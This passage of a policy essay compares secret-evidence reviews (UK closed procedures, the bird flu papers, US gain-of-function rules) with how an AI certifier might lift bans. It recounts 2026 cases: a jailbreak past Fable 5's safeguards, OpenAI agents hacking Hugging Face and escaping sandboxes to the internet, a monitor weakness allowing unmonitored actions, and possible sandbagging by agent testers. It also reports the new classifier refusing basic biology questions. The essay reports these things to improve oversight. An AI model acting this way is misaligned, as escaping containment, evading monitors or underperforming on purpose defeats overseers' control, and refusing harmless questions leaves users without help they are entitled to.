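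The gist would also need to serve a different purpose. AF needed to recognise events in his own life, whereas outside scientists need enough detail to suggest a test or point out a flaw. They would learn almost nothing from "The model passed its shutdown tests", but if the gist added that the model had no internet access during those tests, they would know what to ask about.

### What the Ouseley review found

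The 2013 Act required an independent review of its closed procedures after five years, but the government did not appoint Sir Duncan Ouseley, a retired High Court judge, to conduct it until 2021. The special advocates were already unhappy, and 33 of them made a joint submission, which appeared in UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2021). They later replied to the government's submission. In December 2021, the blog noted that the government had not published its submission, so the public could read only the special advocates' side.

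Ouseley's review appeared in November 2022 as the UK government's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure*. He accepted that the courts needed the procedure but found the support for special advocates inadequate. He recommended more staff and resources for the office that assists them, better training, and a proper way to find earlier secret judgments. Without those judgments, an advocate might not know that a court had already rejected the government's argument in another case.

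The UK government replied in May 2024. The minister praised Ouseley's work and wrote that closed procedures properly balanced open justice with national security. Angus McCullough, a special advocate since 2002, complained in *Washed-up* (2024) that the government seemed to have deliberately resisted the advocates' offers to help with its response. He would not return to the role until the government had implemented Ouseley's recommendations, and wanted "concrete measures rather than open-ended declarations of intent".

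McCullough's refusal shows that special advocates have some power, because the government needs qualified people to do the work. But their participation can also make a procedure look fairer than it is. For example, an AI certifier could appoint a critic, give them two weeks and no technical staff, and then announce that an opponent had examined everything.

### Who would argue for keeping an AI ban

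In a UN or British case, the person under restrictions wants them lifted, and a government usually argues for keeping them. A closed session on lifting an AI ban might have nobody arguing to keep it, and the people who would bear the risk would not be present. The company would want approval, and the government might want the economic or military benefits. The certifier's staff should be neutral, but after months of working with the company they might start to share its assumptions.

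An AI certifier should therefore appoint an advocate to make the best case for keeping the ban. The advocate would need to read everything the certifier reads, be able to request new tests, and have help from engineers and other specialists. A lawyer working alone might notice that a safety report contradicted itself, but would probably miss a badly designed experiment.

This advocate would have no single client who could offer an alibi, so the main harm from the British ban on consultation would be the loss of outside expertise. If a secret test suggested that a model could help someone make a pathogen, the advocate might need to ask a virologist whether the instructions would work. An independent official, not the company, should decide which questions the advocate may send to outsiders. That official should also be able to clear a specialist to read the evidence.

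An advocate paid to oppose approval could delay a safe and useful product by listing many minor flaws, since any complex AI system has them. But the certifier would still make the decision and could reject weak arguments. It should publish the advocate's main objections and its own replies, leaving out only the details that would cause harm.

An AI ban should continue unless the certifier decides to lift it. Under the UN's rule, by contrast, a restriction ends unless the members agree to keep it. That rule prevents one hostile state from keeping a person under sanctions indefinitely, and the committee can put someone back on the list if it makes a mistake. Releasing a dangerous AI system would be much harder to undo. To stop a single opponent from blocking approval forever, the law could let the certifier overrule the advocate, provided it gives its reasons in public.

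## The bird flu papers and the end of the US pause on risky virus research

States keep the intelligence in a sanctions case secret mainly to protect their sources, but hazardous research raises a different problem because the findings themselves are dangerous. US officials faced this problem in two connected cases. In 2011 and 2012 they had to decide whether journals should print two papers on bird flu in full. In 2014 they paused funding for similar experiments, and in 2017 they allowed it again.

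Both cases involved gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. Virologists do some of it to learn which natural viruses might start a pandemic. In the first case, the government's advisers wanted to withhold the methods but published their own names, votes and reasons. In the second, the government kept the reviewers and their reasons secret too, although publishing those would have been much less dangerous than publishing the methods.

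### The request to redact two papers

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but by 2011 it had killed about 60% of those known to have caught it. That year, two teams reported that they had made versions of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands submitted his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin submitted his to *Nature*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded both studies.

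The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts, to review the papers. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but omit the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) agreed and forwarded the advice, which was not binding. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the official statements.

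In 2005 the board had supported full publication of research that reconstructed the 1918 flu virus. This time its members called their advice "unprecedented" and defended it in a signed article in *Science*. They wrote that they had been unanimous, and that the possible harm from publishing everything was unusually large and exceeded the benefits. Readers of the article therefore knew who wanted the methods removed and why, even though they could not see the methods.

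### The plan to share the full text selectively

The journals would consider redacting the papers only if the scientists and health officials who needed the full text could still get it, according to NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012). The US government started looking for a way to give these people access. Someone would have to vet the applicants, and Keiji Fukuda of the World Health Organization (WHO) suggested in January 2012 that vetting was outside his agency's scope, according to KFF, a health policy organisation.

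On 16 and 17 February the WHO brought 22 people to Geneva to discuss the papers. They read both the full and redacted versions under strict security. They concluded that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers, partly because the experiments used familiar methods and a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing.

The other obstacle was practical, because somebody would have to decide who qualified, send the details securely to laboratories in many countries, and make sure the recipients kept them secret. The participants thought such a system might be useful one day, but nobody could build it in time. They preferred full publication after a delay, during which the WHO would explain the research to the public and experts would review its safety.

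CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reported that two participants did not support full publication: NSABB chair Paul Keim and Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute for infectious diseases. The group also included Fouchier, Kawaoka and editors from both journals. Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, objected that society should decide how safe is safe enough, not experts with "a horse in the race". The experts were well placed to judge whether redaction would work, but this did not qualify them to decide how much risk everyone else should accept.

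Selective sharing could be easier for an AI certifier than it was under the flu scheme, which had to reach every laboratory that might use the details to watch for outbreaks. A certifier only needs enough independent experts to check its decision, and the Geneva meeting showed that 22 people could read hazardous papers in a controlled setting. The certifier should arrange this access before testing starts to avoid the delay in the flu case. In March 2012, about three months after the board asked for redactions, the US government still had no system for sharing the full papers.

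The Geneva group's doubts about redaction also apply to AI. If a certifier reports that testers got past a model's safeguards with a certain kind of request but removes the exact words, a skilled reader might recover them in an afternoon. To check for this before publication, the certifier could ask a cleared specialist who has not seen the original to fill the gaps in the redacted version.

### The reversal in March 2012

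The NSABB met again in closed session on 29 and 30 March. Kawaoka and Fouchier had revised their papers to clarify their results. The board also considered unpublished data about the virus in nature and received a classified briefing from national security officials. It then voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

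NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the majority's and the minority's reasons. The majority did not think the revised papers would help anyone cause harm in the near term. It thought the results could improve monitoring of the virus, and worried that other countries would resent the United States for withholding information relevant to their health. The minority thought Fouchier's paper would directly enable misuse, and that existing monitoring was too weak to benefit from it soon.

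All 18 voting members had access to the revised papers, so secrecy did not cause the split. The board later acknowledged that such assessments depend on "informed but subjective judgments". An AI certifier's cleared reviewers may disagree in the same way. The public would learn much more from a published vote of 12 to 6 than from an announcement that the experts had approved.

The reversal does not prove that the board's first decision was wrong. In December, members could recommend redaction and still hope that health officials would get the details. By March, they knew there was no arrangement for sharing them. Some may have voted to publish because redaction would have kept the information from people who needed it, but the published findings do not show how many had this reason.

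NIH's director and the health secretary accepted the recommendations in April (Collins (2012), in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*). The Dutch government was still reviewing Fouchier's work separately. The journals published both papers in full in May and June, according to CIDRAP News' *WHO offers some guidance on risky H5N1 studies*.

In its November draft, the board proposed four signs that a bird flu study might need restricted publication:

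- The research creates a strain that could cause substantial harm.
- The harm could happen soon.
- Vaccines, drugs or other defences are inadequate.
- Someone could misuse the findings with little extra information and with skills and materials that are easy to get.

A certifier could adapt these four signs into a public test for withholding AI findings. The third sign also suggests when secrecy should end, because the board thought it might be appropriate to delay publication until defences were ready. People could still disagree about the test's results, because the board thought a study with only some of the signs could qualify, and that a single sign might be decisive.

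### The dispute over the classified briefing

In a letter to NIH that was later leaked, Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters, complained that the organisers of the March meeting had designed its agenda to produce the result. CIDRAP News reported his complaints in *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012). Osterholm directed the research centre that publishes CIDRAP News, but Scientific American also covered the letter, in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*.

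Osterholm argued that the decision would affect the experts who told the board how easily others could repeat the work, because they did similar research themselves. He also called the classified briefing one of the most incomplete and "useless" he had ever heard. He said it left out the danger of irresponsible scientists repeating the experiments without proper precautions.

Amy Patterson, the NIH official responsible, rejected the charge of bias. According to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012), she replied that Osterholm had not commented on the draft agenda when he had the chance, and that he had presented some of the supposedly missing views himself. She was not allowed to discuss the briefing in detail, but wrote that many members had found it "thorough and helpful".

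Outsiders could find out what research the speakers did, so they could partly assess the complaint about experts with conflicts of interest, but they could not judge the briefing. NIH might have narrowed the dispute without revealing any intelligence by listing the general threats that the briefing covered, such as terrorism, hostile states and careless laboratories. If the list had left out careless laboratories, Osterholm would have had a strong point.

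The leaked letter also revealed that Fouchier had told the closed meeting about another unpublished finding. A dissenter at an AI certifier should have an official way to publish objections after a security check, because nobody gets the chance to remove dangerous details before a leak.

### The funding pause of 2014 to 2017

In October 2014, after several safety failures at federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for certain gain-of-function studies. The pause covered work that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or better at spreading through the air between mammals. The government asked scientists who already had funding for such work to stop voluntarily while it wrote a new policy.

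NIH paid a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to study the risks and benefits. Its report ran to more than 1,000 pages, and the government published a draft for comment. Gryphon mostly compared modified viruses with natural ones, because there was too little data on laboratory mistakes to predict how often a virus would escape.

A comparison of this kind cannot show whether an experiment is safe enough. Suppose, using invented figures, that a modified virus is ten times as likely as a natural one to cause a pandemic after an escape. If the natural virus creates a risk of one in ten million a year, the modified one creates a risk of one in a million, but if the natural risk is one in 10,000, the modified risk is one in 1,000. Similarly, a company could show that its AI system was no more dangerous than an earlier one without showing that either was safe enough.

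In May 2016 the NSABB concluded that only a small share of gain-of-function studies needed extra oversight, and that existing policies did not adequately cover all of those studies. It recommended an additional review before the government funded such a study. It also recommended that an advisory body designed for openness and public involvement keep evaluating the policy as a whole.

HHS issued its new review framework on 19 December 2017, and NIH lifted the pause the same day. The framework was known as P3CO, short for "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight". A proposal first went through ordinary scientific review. If the funding agency expected the work to create or use a virus enhanced in a way that made it likely to spread widely among people and make them seriously ill, it sent the proposal to an HHS committee. The committee considered eight published criteria, including whether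 the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question. The agency then made the final funding decision.

The public could therefore read most of the general argument for ending the pause. But the pause ended because a review procedure existed, before the committee had decided whether any particular experiment was acceptable. Sanders and Casar's bill would end its pause on less advanced AI in a similar way. An AI law with this design should also set disclosure rules for individual approvals, because those will involve the difficult judgments.

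### Approvals without published reasons

In February 2019 Jocelyn Kaiser reported in *Science* that the HHS committee had approved new work by Kawaoka and Fouchier. The government had not announced the approvals. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Tom Inglesby objected in a Washington Post article, *The U.S. is funding dangerous experiments it doesn't want you to know about*. They wanted the government to disclose who had reviewed the projects and why the reviewers had approved them. A reader could look up the eight criteria but not how the committee had applied them.

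HHS replied that the reviews contained confidential information from grant applications. This was a good reason to withhold parts of them. Applications describe unpublished ideas that rivals could copy, and in this field the methods may also be dangerous. But it does not explain why HHS could not announce the approvals with a short summary of its reasons. An invented notice shows how little such a summary would need to reveal:

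> The committee reviewed a proposal to study how bird flu adapts to mammals. Seven members supported funding, expecting the results to improve vaccines. Two opposed it, thinking a safer method would answer the same question. The laboratory must stop and report if the virus becomes more dangerous than expected.

A malicious reader would learn almost nothing useful from this notice. A virologist who knew of a safer method could write to HHS, and a member of Congress could ask why the committee had rejected the minority's argument.

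The public learned even less when a funding agency decided that a proposal did not need committee review. In 2021 NIH told Congress that it had examined plans for bat coronavirus research by EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit that worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and decided that P3CO did not apply. Whether or not NIH was right, outsiders could not dispute its decision before the work went ahead. An AI certifier should publish how many systems it exempts from full review, with a general reason for each.

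In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised HHS for not defining "reasonably anticipated", the phrase that determined which proposals the committee saw. The same month, the NSABB voted to recommend stricter rules and more openness about reviews, including public summaries of the reviewers' conclusions. One expert quoted in The San Juan Daily Star's *Expert panel votes for stricter rules on risky virus research* wanted the White House to go further and create an independent agency. Others worried that the vaguely worded recommendations could discourage useful, low-risk research.

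### Reviewer safety and candour

Officials had better arguments for hiding the reviewers' names than for hiding their reasons. Someone who approves a controversial experiment may receive threats, as many scientists did when they spoke publicly about COVID-19. Naming reviewers could also make them less frank. Virology is a small field, and a junior researcher might hesitate to criticise a famous laboratory whose director could later review her grant application. Scientific journals often keep reviewers anonymous for the same reason.

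Outsiders can't check anonymous reviewers for conflicts of interest. Osterholm could object to the experts who spoke in March 2012 because he knew who they were. If a government keeps reviewers anonymous, an official outside the funding agency should check their interests and publish the result. The government could also publish the names of everyone in a large pool of reviewers without revealing who worked on which project.

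The NSABB is evidence against the argument about candour. Its members deliberated in private but served under their own names, and six of them still opposed the majority. The record cannot show whether some reviewers would have spoken more freely anonymously, and the vote took place before COVID-19 made virology so politically bitter. Still, the case suggests that a body can publish its membership, vote and reasons without suppressing all dissent.

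An AI certifier should name the people who vote to lift a ban, because they exercise public power and can receive protection if they need it. Technical reviewers have a stronger claim to temporary anonymity, especially if companies might pressure them or offer them jobs. Protecting either group would not justify withholding an explanation of the decision, since it can be published unsigned.

### The 2025 order and the 2026 policy

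In 2024 the government published a broader policy that would replace P3CO in May 2025 (Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*). On 5 May 2025, just before it did, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and required another policy within 120 days. In a fact sheet, the White House criticized earlier policies for lacking "adequate enforcement, transparency, and top-down oversight" (AllSides' *Trump keeps promise by signing EO banning federal funding for gain-of-function research* (2025)).

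The White House missed its deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The U.S. Government's new *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Research that might meet the definition can go ahead only after a single independent body has reviewed it and made a recommendation to the funding agency.

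The policy partly addresses the problem of proposals that never reach a reviewer. Scientists must state in writing whether their work falls within the definitions, and the review body may audit up to 25% of the "no" answers each year. Suppose 1,000 scientists answer no and ten of them are wrong. A random audit of 250 answers would have about a 6% chance of missing all ten, assuming the auditors recognised wrong answers. An AI certifier could audit companies' claims to be exempt in the same way, though the audit would need to be compulsory to have much effect.

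The policy does less to improve openness. The review body must report publicly each year on its recommendations, but the reporting clause does not mention votes or reasons. The body must also avoid releasing information that might compromise national security, the safety of research, business secrets or sensitive details about identifiable people. Officials could use the last exception to withhold reviewers' names. A yearly report could also arrive months after an experiment had started.

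*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from ASPR, the HHS office for emergency preparedness, promises a "public-facing" body that will restore public trust, but the agencies that fund the research will set it up. *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (Snyder, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) had proposed an independent authority for the life sciences. Agencies can appoint independent people, but outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the appointees are independent if the members and their reasons stay secret.

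Published reasons matter more when the rules are vague. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the new policy's wording could confuse scientists about which studies the government will fund. Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, reads the policy as a ban on experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. But its definition covers only research that could have "significant negative societal consequences", and a footnote requires officials to weigh these against any help the research would give to new medical treatments. Two careful reviewers could reach opposite conclusions about the same proposal. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends defined criteria and a transparent method for making these decisions.

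The suspension of funding will end much as the earlier pause did. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gives agencies 90 days to establish the review body and 120 days to publish their guidance, though it also gives a figure of 180 days for the guidance. Projects that NIH has flagged stay paused until both are in place, and the government can then process them under the new rules. The public will be able to see that the body exists, but its annual report may not explain why it allowed a particular experiment.

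## Two AI restrictions lifted in 2026 on partly unpublished evidence

In 2026, two restrictions on AI models ended within three weeks of starting. The US government lifted export controls on two of Anthropic's models after 18 days, and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, resumed training its most capable models after an 11-day pause. By comparison, the first US pause on risky virus research lasted about three years. Neither AI restriction was a ban on general autonomous AI, but in both cases someone had to decide whether a powerful AI system was safe enough, and outsiders saw only part of the evidence.

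### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations to use for defending computer systems.

On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

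The government acted after it learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic describes the report only in general terms. The researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic considered this a minor jailbreak. It said less capable models could find the same flaws, and every model it tested, including other companies' models, could write the same demonstration. It also said it had set Fable 5's safeguards to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that the Amazon technique had only got into this margin. In an earlier statement, quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'*, the company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases,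 but only through a transparent process set out in law. It warned that no company could release a new model if a single narrow jailbreak was enough to ban one.

The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a selected group of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). In a letter to the company, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that their talks had made "significant progress" and that Anthropic was committed to working with the government on standards for security assessments. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, from a newsletter that discloses its founder's seat on Amazon's board, describes the letter.

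The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. This makes sense if the government was judging the users as well as the model, but it did not publish how it chose them.

On 30 June the government lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Fable 5 now passes blocked requests to an older model. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests.

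### What outsiders could check

The table lists the main claims that Anthropic and Lutnick made about the decision.

| Claim | Who made it | Could outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards | Anthropic | Not directly, but Anthropic had no reason to invent it |
| Less capable models could do the same things | Anthropic | Only with the details of Amazon's report |
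| The new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases | Anthropic | No, because Anthropic did not publish the prompts or the number of attempts |
| Government testers found the safeguards "extraordinarily strong" | Anthropic, describing the testers' view | Not from Anthropic's post, which gives no test results |
| Nobody had found a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of dangerous behaviour | Anthropic | Someone could disprove it by finding one, but nobody could confirm it |
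| The new classifier blocks more harmless requests | Anthropic | Yes, by using the model |
| The talks had made "significant progress" | Lutnick | No, without knowing what the government had asked for |
| Fable had "alignment" with US interests | Lutnick | No, because this does not refer to any published test |

The government testers did not work for Anthropic, but they came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary announced the decision. Their verdict would also be more convincing in their own words, with the number of attempts they made and any reservations they had. Anthropic, which summarized the verdict, was the company that most wanted the controls to end.

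Anthropic also wrote that the testers praised both the old safeguards and the new ones. If the old safeguards were already extraordinarily strong, the testers' verdict does not explain why the government restricted the models on 12 June or what had changed by 30 June. A certifier should ask its testers to run the same test before and after a fix and publish both results.

Even if the classifier stops 99% of attempts, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once, assuming each attempt is independent. Anthropic says the answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. The safety of the fix therefore depends on this second claim, which outsiders cannot check either. The 99% figure also covers only the technique in Amazon's report, not variations on it.

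Users could see the new classifier's drawbacks but not how much safer it made the model. Some soon complained that Fable 5 refused basic biology questions and restricted coding tasks. Anthropic did open a scheme for security researchers to submit new jailbreaks, which gives outsiders a way to find failures after the decision.

Lutnick's reasons are the hardest to assess. In AI research, "alignment" usually means that a system pursues the goals its developers intended. Alignment with US interests could have that meaning, or it could mean that the company had agreed to cooperate with the government. In its post, Anthropic also promised officials early access to future models, technical staff to work with government evaluators, and computing power for government research. Outsiders could not tell whether the controls ended because of the new classifier, these promises or both.

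Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had called Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. That dispute gives people a reason to wonder whether the June controls were political, though it doesn't show that they were. To avoid such doubts, a certifier should publish its conditions and show how the company met each one. If the company also makes promises unrelated to safety, the certifier should say that those promises played no part in the decision.

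### The June 2026 executive order

Ten days before the government imposed the controls, President Trump signed an executive order on testing powerful AI models. The Federal Register published the full text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

Section 3 gives officials 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" that measures the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They must also set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. Officials can share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the section does not require them to publish the threshold or any results.

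The same section calls for a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer could ask whether its model is covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The developer and the government could then choose those partners together. Confidentiality and intellectual property rules would protect the developer's secrets.

The order states that the section does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were compulsory, so the government must have relied on other powers. A developer could therefore decline the voluntary test and still have its model taken off the market. This risk gives companies a strong incentive to volunteer and makes it more important for the public to know what the test involves.

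The public has learned very little about the framework. An official confirmed that the White House had met its 1 August deadline but gave no details of the framework, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. Later in August, the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

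People know that the framework exists. But if the government announced that a model had passed, they would not know what standard it had met or whether the threshold had changed since the previous model.

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), the AI policy consultant Michelle De Mooy accepts that security reviews before release are reasonable, but argues that the government can publish its thresholds without revealing its methods. It has done this for decades with other technologies that have both civilian and military uses. Export rules stated the encryption key length or computer performance that triggered a review, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified.

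A threshold for AI would be harder to write than one for encryption, because anyone can read the length of an encryption key from a product's specification, whereas any measure of a model's ability to attack computers depends on how it is tested. Publishing the full test could help developers train their models to pass it. But publishing only a threshold, such as "can break into a well-defended company network without human help", would tell an attacker almost nothing, and outsiders could at least have asked whether Amazon's findings came close to it.

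The benchmarking process is also too narrow to be the test for lifting an AI ban. It covers cyber capabilities, but a certifier would also need to know, for example, whether a model could help someone make a pathogen or would resist being switched off.

### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI had already paused some of its work that summer. In July its AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision, hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. This form of training rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave a second reason for caution, which was early evidence that its Astra model might have "Critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in the company's safety rules.

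In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI said it had contained the incident, and it stopped training its most capable models while it improved its security.

Press reports disagree about when the model gained access. Jaspreet Singh of Reuters gave the date as 2 September. But OpenAI said it resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, so the pause began on 20 September. The Insider's Russian-language report, *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета*, also places it late in the month. OpenAI is unlikely to have waited 18 days to respond, so the incident almost certainly happened on 20 September, and "September 2" is probably a slip.

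Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own systems. Some of these weaknesses let agents escape and reach the internet. OpenAI said it had fixed the problems, tightened its network restrictions, and improved its systems for monitoring agents and shutting them down. It also barred internet access during the training of its most advanced models.

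OpenAI published this explanation on 23 October, 22 days after training had resumed. Independent engineers can check one part of it without access to OpenAI's systems. The agents had found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and Brotli's developers have since released updated versions and a public record of the flaw, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Those organisations may be able to compare OpenAI's account with their own records, though each would see only a small part of what happened.

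Outsiders could not check the most important claim, that the new defences were good enough. OpenAI wrote that it had not found a route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that were difficult to use, or routes where the monitors would have noticed the agent. A public summary should give the number of routes of each kind that remained when training restarted, even without describing them.

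AI agents can try far more attacks than a human team, but they might deliberately underperform as testers. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists this behaviour, known as sandbagging, among the risks the company was still learning to measure. If some agents had sandbagged, OpenAI would have found fewer weaknesses and its systems would have looked safer than they were. There is no evidence that this happened, but the possibility is a good reason to have people or another company's models repeat some of the tests.

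### The METR and Redwood review

On 22 October, the day before OpenAI's explanation, the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research published a summary of their review of OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. Each had sent one researcher. The two researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. OpenAI's people accompanied them on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the building (The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*).

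The researchers found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness that affected its "production safeguards", but METR and Redwood said they had not verified the fixes. The wording also leaves unclear whether OpenAI fixed any weaknesses that did not affect those safeguards.

This review ran from 21 July to 11 August and ended about 40 days before the September pause began, so it was not an independent check on the decision to resume training, although the two announcements came a day apart. It assessed the monitoring system as it stood on 21 July and earlier, and OpenAI was already expanding that system during the review.

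The findings still bear on the decision because OpenAI's claim about routes to the internet depends partly on its monitors detecting an agent that escapes, and two researchers had recently found a way around those monitors in three weeks. OpenAI may well have fixed the problem, but without an outside check, readers have only the company's word that it did.

The review's disclosure rules were also weaker than a certifier should accept. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. METR and Redwood let OpenAI redact sensitive information from the October summary and could not independently disclose what it had removed, so readers could not tell whether the company had removed something important. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) stated whether redactions had affected its conclusions. METR and Redwood said they expected more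 openness in future reviews.

OpenAI had good security and commercial reasons to control some of the information, although the supervised visits and company devices already made it harder for the evaluators to take trade secrets to rivals. But neither reason required the evaluators to stay silent about whether the redactions mattered.

### How the two decisions compare

The US government lifted the restriction on Anthropic's models, while OpenAI lifted its own. OpenAI therefore owned most of the evidence, chose the tests, judged the results and gained from a favourable answer. It deserves some credit for pausing, since no law seems to have required it to. But nobody outside the company had to agree before it restarted, so the pause provides little evidence of how well a certifier could resist pressure from a developer. The Fable 5 case is a closer comparison because the government could have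 refused to lift the restriction, although it still relied on Anthropic to build the fix.

OpenAI had published more of its criteria in advance. Its 2025 rules require systems with Critical capabilities to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, even during development. OpenAI had also promised to slow or stop work that it could not make safe enough. These commitments cover when the company should pause but include no measurable test for resuming.

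Some of the standards OpenAI set in August were more precise. It aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting a concern, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. If the alert suggested a serious security breach, staff then had 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm or else pause the activity. OpenAI could have reported how often it met both deadlines during the September tests without revealing how the monitors worked, and readers could have compared the result with the August standards.

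The government had no comparable public standard for Fable 5. Anthropic itself complained that governments had no agreed way to decide when a jailbreak was serious enough to act on. It proposed scoring each one on four questions:

- How much more can an attacker do than with existing tools?
- How many kinds of attack does the jailbreak make possible?
- How much effort does it take to turn the jailbreak into an attack?
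- How easily could someone else discover it?

These are sensible questions, and a certifier could publish the scores without publishing the jailbreak. But Anthropic proposed them on the day the controls ended, and is developing them with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Companies know a lot about jailbreaks, but they also have an interest in a scale that rates most jailbreaks as minor. The certifier should set the score that would keep a restriction in place, and do so before it knows how any particular model will perform.

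Government researchers tested Anthropic's new safeguards before Fable 5 returned, while press accounts of OpenAI's restart describe only tests that the company ran itself. The Fable 5 decision was better on this point, but the public learned little from the government's tests because Anthropic described them in a single sentence. If CAISI had published even a page of results, outsiders could have judged how much to trust its approval.

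The public explanations also came too late for anyone to influence either decision. Lutnick and Anthropic explained the end of the export controls on the day it was announced, and OpenAI waited three weeks to explain its decision to resume training. OpenAI had reason to withhold details of flaws in other people's software until the developers had fixed them. That does not explain why it didn't say on 1 October that training had resumed, what kinds of tests it had run, and that no outsider had verified the results.

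Acting quickly was easier to defend in these cases than it would be when lifting an AI ban, because both decisions could be reversed. Anthropic had shown on 12 June that it could switch off both models for everyone within a day, and OpenAI could stop training again. Even so, an escaped agent may do damage before anyone stops it. A certifier could follow the 26 June approval and start with a small group of users, on systems the developer can still switch off. It should publish its reasons before that first step and before each expansion, so that critics have a chance to find mistakes while they can still be corrected.

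## Redacted AI risk reports and the reviewers who read the full text

Anthropic and OpenAI explained their 2026 decisions briefly, but AI companies also publish long risk reports about their models, with some passages redacted. In a few cases, an outside reviewer has read the full report and told the public whether the redacted passages mattered. An AI certifier would have to do the same, because a company that wanted a ban lifted would probably submit such a report as its main evidence.

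### What the law lets developers withhold

California's law on advanced AI, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a transparency report by the time they release a new model. Developers with annual revenues above $500 million must also use the report to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results and state how far outside evaluators took part.

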